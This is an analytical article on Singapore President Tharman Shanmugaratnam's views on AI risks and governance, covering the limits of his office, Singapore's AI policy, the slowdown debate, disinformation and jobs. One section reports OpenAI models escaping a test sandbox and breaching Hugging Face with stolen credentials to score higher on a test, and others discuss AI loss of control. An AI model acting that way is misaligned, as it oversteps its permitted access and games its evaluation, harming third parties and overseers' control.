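# Tharman Shanmugaratnam on AI's risks to society and how to govern them

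## Who Tharman is and for whom he speaks

Tharman Shanmugaratnam is an economist and former finance minister who has been President of Singapore since September 2023. He argues that societies cannot leave artificial intelligence (AI) to market competition or great-power rivalry, because the leading companies have strong reasons to put speed ahead of safety. In *Regulating AI* (2024), he argued that regulators should get as much good from the technology as they can and prevent its worst harms, while accepting that some harm will still occur. He repeatedly warns of lost jobs and the erosion of public trust, among other harms.

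Singapore's President is head of state but does not run the government. He has no role in making AI policy and faces limits on what he may say about it in public. He sometimes speaks for himself and sometimes reads out the Cabinet's words. The Istana, his official residence and office, publishes transcripts of both on the same website, so it is easy to quote one as if it were the other.

### From the central bank to the presidency

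Tharman started out as an economist at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, and became its managing director before entering politics in 2001. His official biography, the Istana's *President Tharman Shanmugaratnam*, lists him as education minister from 2003 to 2008, finance minister from 2007 to 2015, deputy prime minister from 2011 to 2019, and then senior minister until 2023. He also chaired the Monetary Authority from 2011 to 2023.

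Much of Tharman's work in government concerned jobs and training. He led SkillsFuture, a national programme that began in 2014 and supports training throughout working life. Singapore's government, employers and unions settle labour questions jointly, a practice called tripartism, and from 2011 to 2016 he chaired the tripartite councils that tried to raise productivity through innovation and skills. During the pandemic he chaired the National Jobs Council. The national union federation gave him its highest award in 2017. Consistent with that record, he discusses retraining displaced workers in both of his main speeches on AI.

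Abroad, his peers chose him as the first Asian chair of the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the policy committee of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which he led from 2011 to 2014. He now chairs the trustees of the Group of Thirty, a body of senior figures from economic policy, finance and academia, and co-chairs the High-Level Advisory Council on Jobs, which the World Bank set up in July 2024. He is also a trustee of the World Economic Forum. These bodies give him access to the people who run treasuries, central banks and large companies, though none of them writes rules for AI. AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 he told finance ministers and central bankers at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok to act quickly on falling graduate hiring.

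He left politics and all his government appointments in July 2023 to stand for President, an office that is non-partisan by law.

### What the office allows

By design, the President has no executive or policy-making role, according to SG101's *The office of Elected President in Singapore*, a government education page. His real powers are custodial. According to the Elections Department Singapore's *The President*, an official guide to the office, he can block spending that draws on financial reserves built up under earlier governments and veto appointments to posts such as chief justice or attorney-general, but he cannot veto a bill that raises taxes or pursue his own foreign policy.

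As President, Tharman must follow the Cabinet's advice when he speaks publicly, especially on legislation or government policy. He may explain how he has used his custodial powers, but these don't cover AI regulation. In private he can tell the prime minister whatever he likes, provided the conversation stays confidential. If he believed that Singapore needed a binding AI law, the public would probably never hear it from him, so his silence is only weak evidence that he agrees with the government.

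When Tharman took office on 14 September 2023, he kept four international posts he had held as senior minister: positions at the Group of Thirty and the World Economic Forum, and the co-chairmanships of a global commission on water and of the advisory board for the United Nations' *Human Development Report*. The government first intended him to hold them in his official capacity. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and now prime minister, told Parliament that this would not work because these bodies want members who contribute independently, whereas a President acting officially could only represent Singapore's position (Wong, 2023, *Opening Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong for the Second Reading Debate*). The attorney-general had advised that the constitution did not clearly provide for any other arrangement.

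On 22 November 2023, Parliament passed a constitutional amendment that lets a President hold international posts in a private capacity. The Parliament of Singapore's *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Amendment No. 3) Bill* (2023) backdated the new Article 22Q to the day Tharman took office. The Cabinet must first advise that the post serves the national interest, and the President must agree. The Cabinet can then advise him on how he carries out the role, or tell him to give it up, and he must comply. Wong told Parliament that, as a general rule, the Cabinet would advise a President not to comment on domestic politics, laws and policies, not to make commitments on Singapore's behalf and not to keep any pay. Subject to that advice, he may act independently.

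The amendment passed by 75 votes to 8, with all seven Workers' Party MPs against, Mothership (2023) reported. One of them, Gerald Giam, asked the House how a President can contribute independently if the Cabinet can instruct him (*Should the President take up external appointments in his private capacity?*, 2023). He had a point. "Private capacity" is slightly misleading, since Wong himself called the posts core to the President's diplomatic role, and the Cabinet keeps the last word. But the standing restrictions mostly concern Singapore's own affairs, so Tharman has considerable room to talk about what AI companies, or Washington and Beijing, ought to do.

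The government must publish each such appointment, with its dates, in the official gazette. According to *President Tharman accepts positions in 4 international organisations* (Kwa, 2023), Tharman's Group of Thirty post runs to the end of 2027, and his World Economic Forum post was originally due to end in August 2025. He seems to have stayed on at the Forum, since its *Annual Report 2025–2026* still lists him as a trustee.

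Article 22Q does not cover Tharman's two fullest statements on AI, which he gave in Singapore in May 2024 and May 2025 at the opening galas of Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference that the government convenes. The ordinary duty to follow Cabinet advice therefore applied. Even so, the day after the second speech, the digital minister, Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, credited the President with the idea of a "broad coalition of the willing" and urged her audience to read his full text. Tharman also speaks in the first person when he rejects a slowdown in AI development as unrealistic and names the option he believes most practical. Most likely, these are his own arguments and the Cabinet was content for him to make them.

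### The President's Address of September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Tharman opened the new Parliament by delivering the President's Address in person. The government wrote the speech, though much of it sounds like him. The Elections Department Singapore lists the address among the President's duties and describes it as a government draft that sets out the government's agenda. Mothership's *President's Address for Parliament opening is prepared by govt of the day* (2025) traced the custom to May 1968, when Singapore's first president, Yusof Ishak, gave the first such address, and compared it with the King's Speech in Britain. The address is meant to inform the whole House, including the opposition, of the government's plans. If another party won power, the President would read that party's programme instead.

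The Istana's *President's Address at the First Session of the 15th Parliament* (2025) discusses AI in one paragraph, in the part on the economy. The government argues that tripartism, the trust built over years among government, employers and unions, gives Singapore an edge because the country can deploy AI faster while managing the disruption to its workforce. Most firms know of AI, but few have seriously transformed themselves with it. The task is therefore to make the technology practical for every enterprise and to retrain every segment of the workforce, so that AI complements human abilities as well as raising efficiency, and the gains spread widely. The government adds that "none of this is inevitable" and that it "must be actively fostered."

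In a separate passage on security, the Address warns that foreign actors will use everything from social media to traditional outlets to spread falsehoods and divide society, so Singaporeans must learn to tell fact from fiction. The passage does not mention AI, so the Address is not evidence for the connection Tharman makes between AI and disinformation in his own speeches.

The AI paragraph in the Address is narrower than *Governing AI*, the speech he had given three months earlier. In that speech, Tharman (2025) described seven or eight companies racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, with safety a secondary objective. He called for international coalitions to set norms. The Address contains neither the race nor the coalitions. The two texts agree more closely on work. In May Tharman had argued that AI could help create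 meaningful jobs, but not if governments left the matter to the market, which is similar to the Address's line "None of this is inevitable".

That overlap is not good evidence that he drafted the line. Tharman spent 22 years in politics, most of them as a minister, and ran the training programme that the government's plans still rely on, so he and the Cabinet could easily have arrived at the same sentence separately. Politicians do not always distinguish his views from the government's. When Parliament debated the Address later that month, Wong (2025), in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Debate on the President's Address 2025*, said that President Tharman had set out "the key priorities for this term of Government". That is constitutionally correct, since the President delivered them, but anyone who quotes the AI paragraph as Tharman's personal view is quoting the Cabinet.

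### Singapore's own AI policy

Singapore's AI policy, which Tharman may not criticise in public, relies mainly on guidance. The country has no AI-specific regulation or legislation, according to a 2026 survey of its rules by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Instead, it has frameworks and testing tools, including AI Verify, which companies can use to test their systems, and a January 2026 framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Under that framework, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) expects organisations that deploy agents to keep people accountable for them. MDDI calls the guidelines on what companies should disclose about their chatbots a "voluntary baseline".

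MPs have pressed the government to do more. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, one asked whether Singapore would make content filters and digital watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied in February that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that the government was offering practical support in the meantime. Another MP asked what would trigger regulation. MDDI answered in July that it depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm may follow and whether existing measures deal with that harm. In MDDI's view, ordinary law already covers many AI risks. For example, an employer that uses AI in hiring must still meet the requirements of the coming workplace fairness legislation.

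Tharman mentioned this contrast in 2025, noting that Singapore had guidelines for AI in healthcare while the European Union had "gone further" and legislated. He was careful not to say which he preferred. The remark fits both the rules of his office and his general case for [regulating by sector](), so we can infer little from it about what he would do if the choice were his.

The government also has an industrial strategy alongside the guidance. It launched its current national AI strategy in December 2023 under the slogan of AI for the public good. Fortune (2026) reported that Wong used his February 2026 budget speech to announce a National AI Council, which he would chair, with "missions" in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. These sectors produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. The government updated the strategy on 20 May 2026. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's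 National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises the ten priorities, which range from computing power and research, with more than S$1 billion of public money between 2025 and 2030, to AI literacy for workers of all ages.

The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, the full text of the May 2026 revision, repeats the worry in the Address about firms that know of AI but have not changed. Most businesses and workers that have taken up AI are still experimenting, and relatively few see returns across a whole enterprise. The government fears what it calls K-shaped outcomes, in which a small group of firms, workers and countries pulls far ahead of the rest. One response is a programme to help 10,000 enterprises over three years move from trying AI to using it in their daily operations.

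By the autumn of 2026 Wong was also speaking about control of the technology itself. On 22 September he wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as he joined the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, on the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reported that the signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols and governments to coordinate common standards. The head of government's position is now close to the one Tharman had held since 2024, when he warned of AI in weapons and surveillance systems "going rogue".

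Tharman's and Wong's views on work are even harder to distinguish. On 12 October, the day Tharman spoke about graduate hiring in Bangkok, Wong asked employers at a bank's conference in Singapore not to automate the routine tasks that junior staff learn from. Devaraj (2026), in *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*, reported that Wong wants companies to roll AI out over a decade or so, slowly enough for displaced workers to retrain, and that the government is working on this with its tripartite partners. The bank's chief executive asked whether Wong's May Day pledge to protect every worker, if not every job, meant adopting AI a bit more slowly so that nobody is left behind. Wong replied that Singapore had chosen the harder road, and that letting AI cause mass unemployment would bring a severe backlash against the technology.

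## Why he wants regulation to avoid the worst, not every harm

Tharman wants rules that aim to prevent the worst harms from AI, not every harm. He calls this the "next best" option, having concluded that slowing the development of the technology itself would not work. That would be a more drastic step than Wong's, who wants companies to bring AI into the workplace slowly. Tharman made his fullest case in *Governing AI*, his May 2025 speech at Asia Tech x Singapore, which opens with three observations about AI and then considers three responses.

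### Understanding, optimism and incentives

Tharman began by claiming that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, including that of the scientists who build it. A year earlier he had said only that it was outrunning public policy. The newer claim is stronger, because a slow regulator can catch up by hiring experts only if the experts understand the technology. People at the top of the industry have since made similar admissions. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no lab has solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

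He then described an "optimism gap" between people who expect AI to bring wide benefits and people who fear profound risks. He thinks this gap is larger than for any earlier technology. He thinks nobody has to choose a side, because the "boosters" and the "doomsters" are both very likely right.

For most of the harms he discusses, that is reasonable, since a country can have better cancer diagnosis and worse elections at the same time. It fails for the most extreme fears, because if a superintelligent system escaped human control for good, there might be no benefits left to weigh against the loss. Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act on that possibility now by banning superintelligence, rather than waiting for "another warning shot". Tharman has not answered Miotti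 directly, but his main objection to a slowdown, that somebody will always cheat, would also apply to a ban.

Tharman's last observation is that the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence put speed before safety. He does not think they mean harm, but they and their investors believe that whoever gets there first will gain a great deal. The companies do work on faults such as hallucination, when a model makes things up, but meanwhile the models keep getting larger and more complex. He argued that rivalry between states skews priorities in a similar way, because a lead in the most advanced systems does not by itself improve anyone's healthcare or schooling.

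The companies' own staff have largely confirmed this account. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledged that no lab could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Others judge the companies' motives more harshly than Tharman does. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

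There is some evidence on the other side. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and that the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). It also moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors do not always punish caution. Still, the delay is short. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that Anthropic wants other companies to do the same, as a firm might if it doubted it could hold back for long by itself.

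### Why he rejects a slowdown

If incentives are skewed in this way, leaving AI to competition is a poor option, and Tharman dismisses it as the "law of the jungle". In his 2024 speech, he said it would let the largest players dictate the norms for medical practice, social media, democracy and even war. Societies would learn only afterwards how much harm the race had done.

He takes a slowdown more seriously, although in 2025 he called it "not realistic". He found the idea tempting because if the world reached superintelligence in thirty years rather than twenty, people would still end up far healthier and more productive than they are today, and governments would have ten more years to agree on standards. But he said that rules have to fit each sector and region, so international agreement on all of them would be extraordinarily difficult. He also said that some would free-ride, moving ahead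 while others held back.

Tharman's point about sectors is weaker than it looks, because a slowdown needs only a limit on how fast a handful of developers build their most capable models, not rules for every hospital and bank. By his own count, there are only seven or eight such developers. Free-riding is the serious problem, as advocates of a slowdown agree. "Pacing the Frontier" did not ask any company to slow down yet. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself and can check on the other. If inspectors could spot a free-rider early, holding back would be less risky. Tharman calls free-riding "the unfortunate reality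 of the world", while the slowdown's supporters think verification could reduce it.

Events so far have mostly supported Tharman's view. Amodei called on AI companies to slow down on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed the call, although The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) found it unclear how far the companies would go. President Trump rejected the idea within days. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, that Congress is divided, and that global cooperation looks unlikely before a major incident. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said a deal could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Money is another obstacle, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is now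 tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

His forecast has therefore held up better than his reasoning. In May 2025 he could treat a slowdown as a proposal from outside the industry. The heads of several AI companies now say they support one, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share a safety standard. Tharman also imagined superintelligence twenty years away, whereas the heads of the biggest AI companies expect machines to overtake human intelligence soon. If they are right, governments have much less time to prepare, and even a short delay would be worth more to them than it seemed in his example.

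### Regulating by sector

Tharman prefers to encourage and regulate AI in the sectors where it can do the most good, above all healthcare. He wants more effort to go into what some call "small AI" (affordable tools built for a particular use, language or place) and less into competing over the biggest general models. Singapore's guidelines, he said, require developers of medical AI to get feedback from clinicians and patients, and he thinks this is in the developers' interest because their products depend on trust.

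Tharman made the political case for this approach in 2024, when he urged governments to look for "early wins" from AI, such as spotting eye disease earlier from medical images, forecasting droughts and floods, detecting fraud, and helping a pupil who is stuck on grade-three maths while the rest of the class moves ahead. These would give the public confidence that AI is on the right track while governments work on the harder problems. He also argued that governance helps innovation last, since AI without norms would eventually "run aground". Similarly, the columnist John Thornhill warned in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction.

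But rules for hospitals and banks do not cover a model that no hospital or bank is using. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a pair of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment inside the company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger research prototype. Nolan reported that the models found a previously unknown vulnerability, got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to breach the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and Axios described the break-in as an attempt to score higher on it. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

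No sector regulator would have had a reason to look. The test was internal, OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, and breaking into computers was a general ability of the models rather than a feature of any product.

Tharman has a partial reply, because he never proposed sector rules alone. In 2024 he asked countries to pool their expertise to test large language models and "red-team" them, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. In 2025 he called for common benchmarks so that people could compare safety across companies. Both measures apply to the model itself, but he has not said who should be able to stop a model that fails.

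Governments can evidently hold back general models. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, though with few rules and little transparency in either case. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has also moved in this direction, saying in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Aviation authorities certify aircraft as well as airlines, so a similar regime for AI would presumably require regulators to approve general models, not just their uses.

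### How "avoiding the worst" became a principle

Tharman's idea began as advice about priorities in November 2023, two months into his presidency, when an interviewer at the Singapore FinTech Festival asked him how to balance AI's promise against its risks. His answer was to look out for the worst things that can happen and try to avoid them (Tharman, 2023, *Transcript of Fireside Chat with President Tharman Shanmugaratnam at Singapore Fintech Festival*). He said regulation was at a very early stage and his "cast of mind" was not to be too comprehensive about it.

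By May 2024 he had turned this into a general argument, borrowing Otto von Bismarck's description of politics as the art of the possible, the attainable, the next best. Tharman argued that nobody can make AI deliver only good, and that a government that tried to remove every risk would have to stop innovation altogether and lose the medical discoveries too. In his view, governments should minimise the damage and help people deal with the rest, for example by teaching them from a young age to handle misinformation.

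He gave a more practical reason in his JY Pillay lecture that November. AI will keep developing faster than regulators can write rules, so they should assume there will be "some bad" and not try to cover everything. In *How we can tackle the world's three 'long challenges'* (Tharman, 2024), he added that regulating AI is not always the best way to solve a problem AI creates. Lost jobs, for instance, call for other economic and social policies.

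In his May 2024 speech, he presented a complete moratorium as the only alternative to the next best. That made his case too easy to argue, since hardly anyone wants to halt medical research. When he argued against a slowdown a year later, he was at least addressing the position his more thoughtful critics hold.

To avoid the worst, regulators have to know beforehand what it is, but Tharman says that even scientists do not properly understand the technology. He offers no test for what counts as "worst", and his examples have changed. In 2023 they included bad financial advice about an ordinary person's life savings. In both 2024 speeches he warned of AI slipping out of human control, but in May 2025 he listed only the erosion of trust and the transformation of warfare as the worst risks.

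The best defence of this approach is that regulators can recognise a type of harm without predicting the event. Most of the harms he cites are hard to undo: a patient's death, a war that nobody intended, an electorate that no longer agrees on basic facts. Companies have tried to specify unacceptable risks in advance. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls, but the company itself judges whether it has reached that level. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed OpenAI may have reached it, based on the Hugging Face break-in, and that at the end of July the company had not confirmed whether it had.

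### Medicine, war and loss of control

Tharman's first example in 2023 was medicine. He expects doctors to use AI much more for diagnosis and treatment, but he wants people to make the life-or-death decisions. He said regulation should "contain" AI in healthcare, by which he meant keeping each decision ethical and in the patient's interest, not holding the technology back. Of the harms he lists, harm to patients suits sector regulation best, because a named doctor is responsible and a health regulator already exists.

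In war, Tharman's main fear is escalation that neither side wants. He said in 2025 that AI can help by detecting threats early but can also push a conflict further than anyone intended, a danger he associates with Henry Kissinger's last book. He wants people to keep making the decisions. In 2024 he argued that even rivals share an interest in this, because if one country's weapons system went rogue, others would respond, with possibly catastrophic results. This argument is persuasive about accidents but less so about weapons that work as designed, since a faster system gives its owner an advantage and waiting for a human decision reduces it.

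Tharman's warnings about control started with weapons and surveillance systems and then widened. In the Pillay lecture, he spoke of AI moving "beyond our control" as it comes to write most AI programs. Anthropic soon reached that point. In June 2026 it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI may be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand that process to a system that isn't clearly aligned. The models that broke into Hugging Face didn't belong to an army or a surveillance agency. Loss of control now looks like the biggest omission from the May 2025 list.

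### Deepfakes, feeds and trust

The harm Tharman raises most often is the loss of trust. He worries less about any single fake than about the combined effect of fakes and social media. In 2023 he described deepfakes and sophisticated misinformation entering platforms whose algorithms already drive people apart. Hearing many views should in theory make people more open-minded, but he said that in practice people too often reinforce the views and emotions they started with.

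He explained the mechanism more fully in June 2025, in *More Than A Quilt* (Tharman, 2025). Platforms earn money from advertising, so they try to hold attention, and negative messages hold it well. Platforms also show people stories that match their politics. Unlike an ordinary product, which satisfies existing preferences, such a feed strengthens them and makes users more partisan, until citizens no longer argue from the same facts. AI-driven search and chatbots could then add large amounts of synthetic media of doubtful origin. He blames incentives, as he does for the AI race. In *How multicultural cohesion can survive* (The Straits Times, 2025), published the same month, he wrote that the companies want to hook people, not to divide society.

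Tharman says studies show the polarising effect but doesn't name them, and the evidence is mixed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The change did not significantly affect how polarised they were. Three months may be too short to undo an effect that builds up over years, but the result should lower confidence that changing the algorithm would repair trust.

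In May 2024 Tharman said that democracies did not yet have the tools to keep elections safe from disinformation. Five months later Singapore's Parliament passed a law banning online election advertising that uses realistic but digitally made or altered content to show candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. The law applies from the issue of the writ of election until polls close, and covers content made by crude editing as well as by AI. Officials can order people and platforms to take material down, and a social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

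Singapore held its first general election under the law on 3 May 2025. Just over three weeks later, Tharman told his Asia Tech audience that "we do not yet have a solution" to the erosion of trust. His statement is consistent with having the law, because the ban is narrow. It does not cover a fake that spreads before the writ of election is issued, a fabricated riot with no candidate in it, or messages in a private chat. It also does not change what social media feeds promote.

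In June 2025 Tharman praised the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to remove hate speech quickly and the largest ones to reduce how much their algorithms amplify disinformation. He said Singapore and Australia also require quick removal of hate speech. He called the Act an important start, but far from a solution. He had been careful not to take sides between guidelines and legislation for medical AI, but he clearly favoured legislation for the media. He said democracy would "gradually unravel" without regulation of the media landscape.

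His account mostly leaves out the danger of chatbots that persuade people through conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The effect on a real election could be much smaller, because people in an experiment have agreed to take part in the conversation. But a chatbot can argue this way without a deepfake or a social media feed, and Singapore's ban would not apply unless it produced a fake of a candidate.

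## Jobs, learning and inequality

Tharman does not expect rules on AI to save many jobs, and he has said a good deal about other policies that might. He has been much less definite about how many jobs are at risk.

### How his forecast moved

At the Singapore FinTech Festival in November 2023, Tharman guessed that AI would replace human tasks faster than earlier technologies had, with no dramatic change for three or four years but a profound effect on the workforce in 10 to 15 years. He cited a recent US study that, as he recalled, found AI could easily replace about 10% of the work in 80% of jobs, and about half the tasks in a quarter of jobs.

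He did not name the study, but it was probably *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. It estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Tharman had therefore raised the second figure from roughly one worker in five to one in four. He also changed its meaning. The paper counted a task as "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and such a task may still need a person. The paper did not predict when any of this would happen, so the timetable was Tharman's own.

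A year later he was more cautious. In the Pillay lecture, Tharman said nobody could rule out bleak scenarios in which AI removes a large share of jobs, including middle-class ones. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he expected AI mostly to complement workers in the short term, but thought that in the long term it would probably be able to take over a much broader range of tasks (Tharman, 2025, *Closing The Jobs Gap*). He thought no one could say whether it would then displace more work than it supported. In March 2026, at a World Bank conference in Rome, he still thought it was too early to tell (Tharman, 2026, *Overcoming Today's Odds*).

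Tharman sounded more certain on 12 October 2026. "This is not a one-off shock. This is a whole new era," he told the panel on jobs and AI in Bangkok, according to *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* (Tham, 2026). The entry-level jobs in which new graduates gain experience were already declining, most of all in technology companies.

This is his firmest statement so far, but it is narrower than the earlier ones. Graduate hiring can fall while total employment grows, so the question he left open in Rome remains unanswered. He also still expects most of the change to be gradual, and said in Bangkok that workers would have time to adapt, with new graduates as the urgent exception (bangkokbiznews, 2026, *‘ปธน.สิงคโปร์’ หนุนใช้ AI พลิกโฉมตลาดแรงงาน*). Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" on the same panel (The Irish Times, 2026, *‘A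 slow-moving tsunami’*).

For graduates, then, his 2023 guess was too optimistic. Less than two years later, in an October 2025 lecture at the IMF, he mentioned fewer entry-level roles in the most exposed sectors (Tharman, 2025, *An Era of Possibility*).

### Are first jobs really disappearing?

Good US evidence supports part of what he says. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment after ChatGPT was released. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. That is what one would expect if AI were replacing the work juniors do while leaving experience valuable, though technology companies cutting back after their pandemic hiring boom may account for some of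 it.

Tharman's broader claims are harder to assess. AsiaOne reported him as saying that US demand for graduates had fallen for the first time in a century and that their wage premium over non-graduates was down significantly. Economists infer demand for graduates from how many there are and how much more they earn than other people. A smaller premium can mean either that employers want fewer graduates or that universities have produced more. Even a fall in demand would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

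In March 2026, Singapore had not yet seen the decline that Tharman had said was becoming clear "across the board in the US and elsewhere". Singapore's Ministry of Manpower (2026) told Parliament that month that the graduate market "remains resilient, at least for now". More than eight in ten university graduates from the class of 2025 had found work by December 2025, about the same as the year before, and vacancies still outnumbered jobseekers.

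### A firm can gain while a society does not

Tharman, a former finance minister, used a thought experiment in his May 2025 speech to explain why he worries about AI even though it makes companies more productive.

When AI lets a firm produce the same output with fewer workers, most of the benefit to society depends on what happens to the workers who leave. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and AI then allows 50 of them to make the same 100. Output per employee at the firm doubles from one unit to two. But if the other 50 stay out of work, output per person across the original 100 is still one unit. If they find jobs in which they make one unit each, it rises to 1.5. If they take worse jobs and make half a unit each, it rises only to 1.25.

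The example holds the firm's output fixed, which is a large assumption. If AI makes the product cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the firm may need some of its workers back. Customers may also spend their savings on other things, which would create jobs in other industries. Economies have usually absorbed new machinery this way. Tharman accepts that creative destruction is healthy, but he pointed out at Davos that the new jobs often appear in different places from the ones lost. New jobs in the capital, for example, are little comfort to people laid off when a call centre closes in another town.

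He also does not say who receives the gain. If each worker earns 0.6 units, wages make up 60 of the 100 units at first and only 30 after the cuts. The other 30 go to the owners or, through lower prices, to customers. Georgieva warns of the same shift when she says AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital.

### Inequality within countries

Earlier automation mostly took over routine work in factories and warehouses. AI affects better-educated, better-paid workers, and in 2023 Tharman saw "something equalising in that". He wondered whether AI's disruptive effects got so much coverage because the people writing the articles were among those threatened.

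He also thought AI might upset the hierarchy of jobs. Once machines can do much of the work that requires a high IQ, society may put more value on emotional intelligence, teamwork and what he called collective imagination. He gave the example of nurses, who with better tools and more information could do more of the patient assessment, build a closer relationship with each patient and work alongside doctors in a new way. He added that emotional intelligence grows with experience, which gives older workers an advantage.

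This is an attractive prospect, but AI could raise nurses' standing without doing much for their pay. Care workers' wages depend heavily on what governments and families can afford, and if thousands of displaced office workers look for jobs in care, the extra competition will hold wages down.

By 2026 he was talking less about equality and more about workers in the middle. In the Istana's *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder* (2026), an interview at Davos in January, he said that Singapore would have to invest in a large middle layer of white-collar workers, and that it was "not obvious that we are going to succeed" in spreading the gains across the workforce. In Bangkok he also warned of a K-shaped economy, in which automation displaces the broad middle. His earlier and later views can both be right, because AI might narrow the gap between an accountant and an electrician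 while widening the gap between both of them and the people who own the systems.

### Inequality between countries

Tharman has been gloomier about poorer countries from the start. In 2023 he said AI would take over much of the world's programming, customer service and outsourced office work. That suited Singapore, which was short of programmers, but developing countries had hoped to catch up through these industries. In Rome he extended the warning to factory work on simple consumer goods, because AI and robotics would increasingly do routine work of every kind.

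That is in tension with what he had said a year earlier. At the World Bank's spring meetings in April 2025, he argued that there were "a lot of legs left" in manufacturing for export. If China moved another 10% of its manufacturing to sub-Saharan Africa, he said, the region's manufacturing workforce would double (Istana's *Transcript of Panel Discussion on Jobs*, 2025). In Bangkok he still listed manufacturing, with healthcare and renewable energy, among the sectors where poorer countries could create jobs that AI cannot easily replace. One of the bigger uncertainties in his case is whether robots will take over this factory work before it moves to Africa.

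Tharman refined the argument at the University of Dar es Salaam in June 2026, saying that Africa may at first lose fewer existing jobs to AI than rich countries do, but that the larger risk is that new jobs never appear (Tharman, 2026, *Investing in the Drivers of Inclusive Growth*). Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, similarly said in Bangkok that the greater danger for developing economies may be that they adopt AI too slowly to create jobs and growth (China Daily, 2026, *AI can help bridge digital gap*). The bank estimates that 2.2 billion people are still offline, and less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries.

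### The 800 million

The figures Tharman uses most often describe a job shortage that comes mainly from demography rather than AI. At Davos in January 2025, he said that 1.2 billion people in developing and emerging economies would enter the workforce over the next ten years and that these economies would produce about 400 million jobs, leaving a gap of 800 million. The people who will be looking for work in the next decade have already been born, and Tharman treats AI as a separate pressure that could make the shortage worse.

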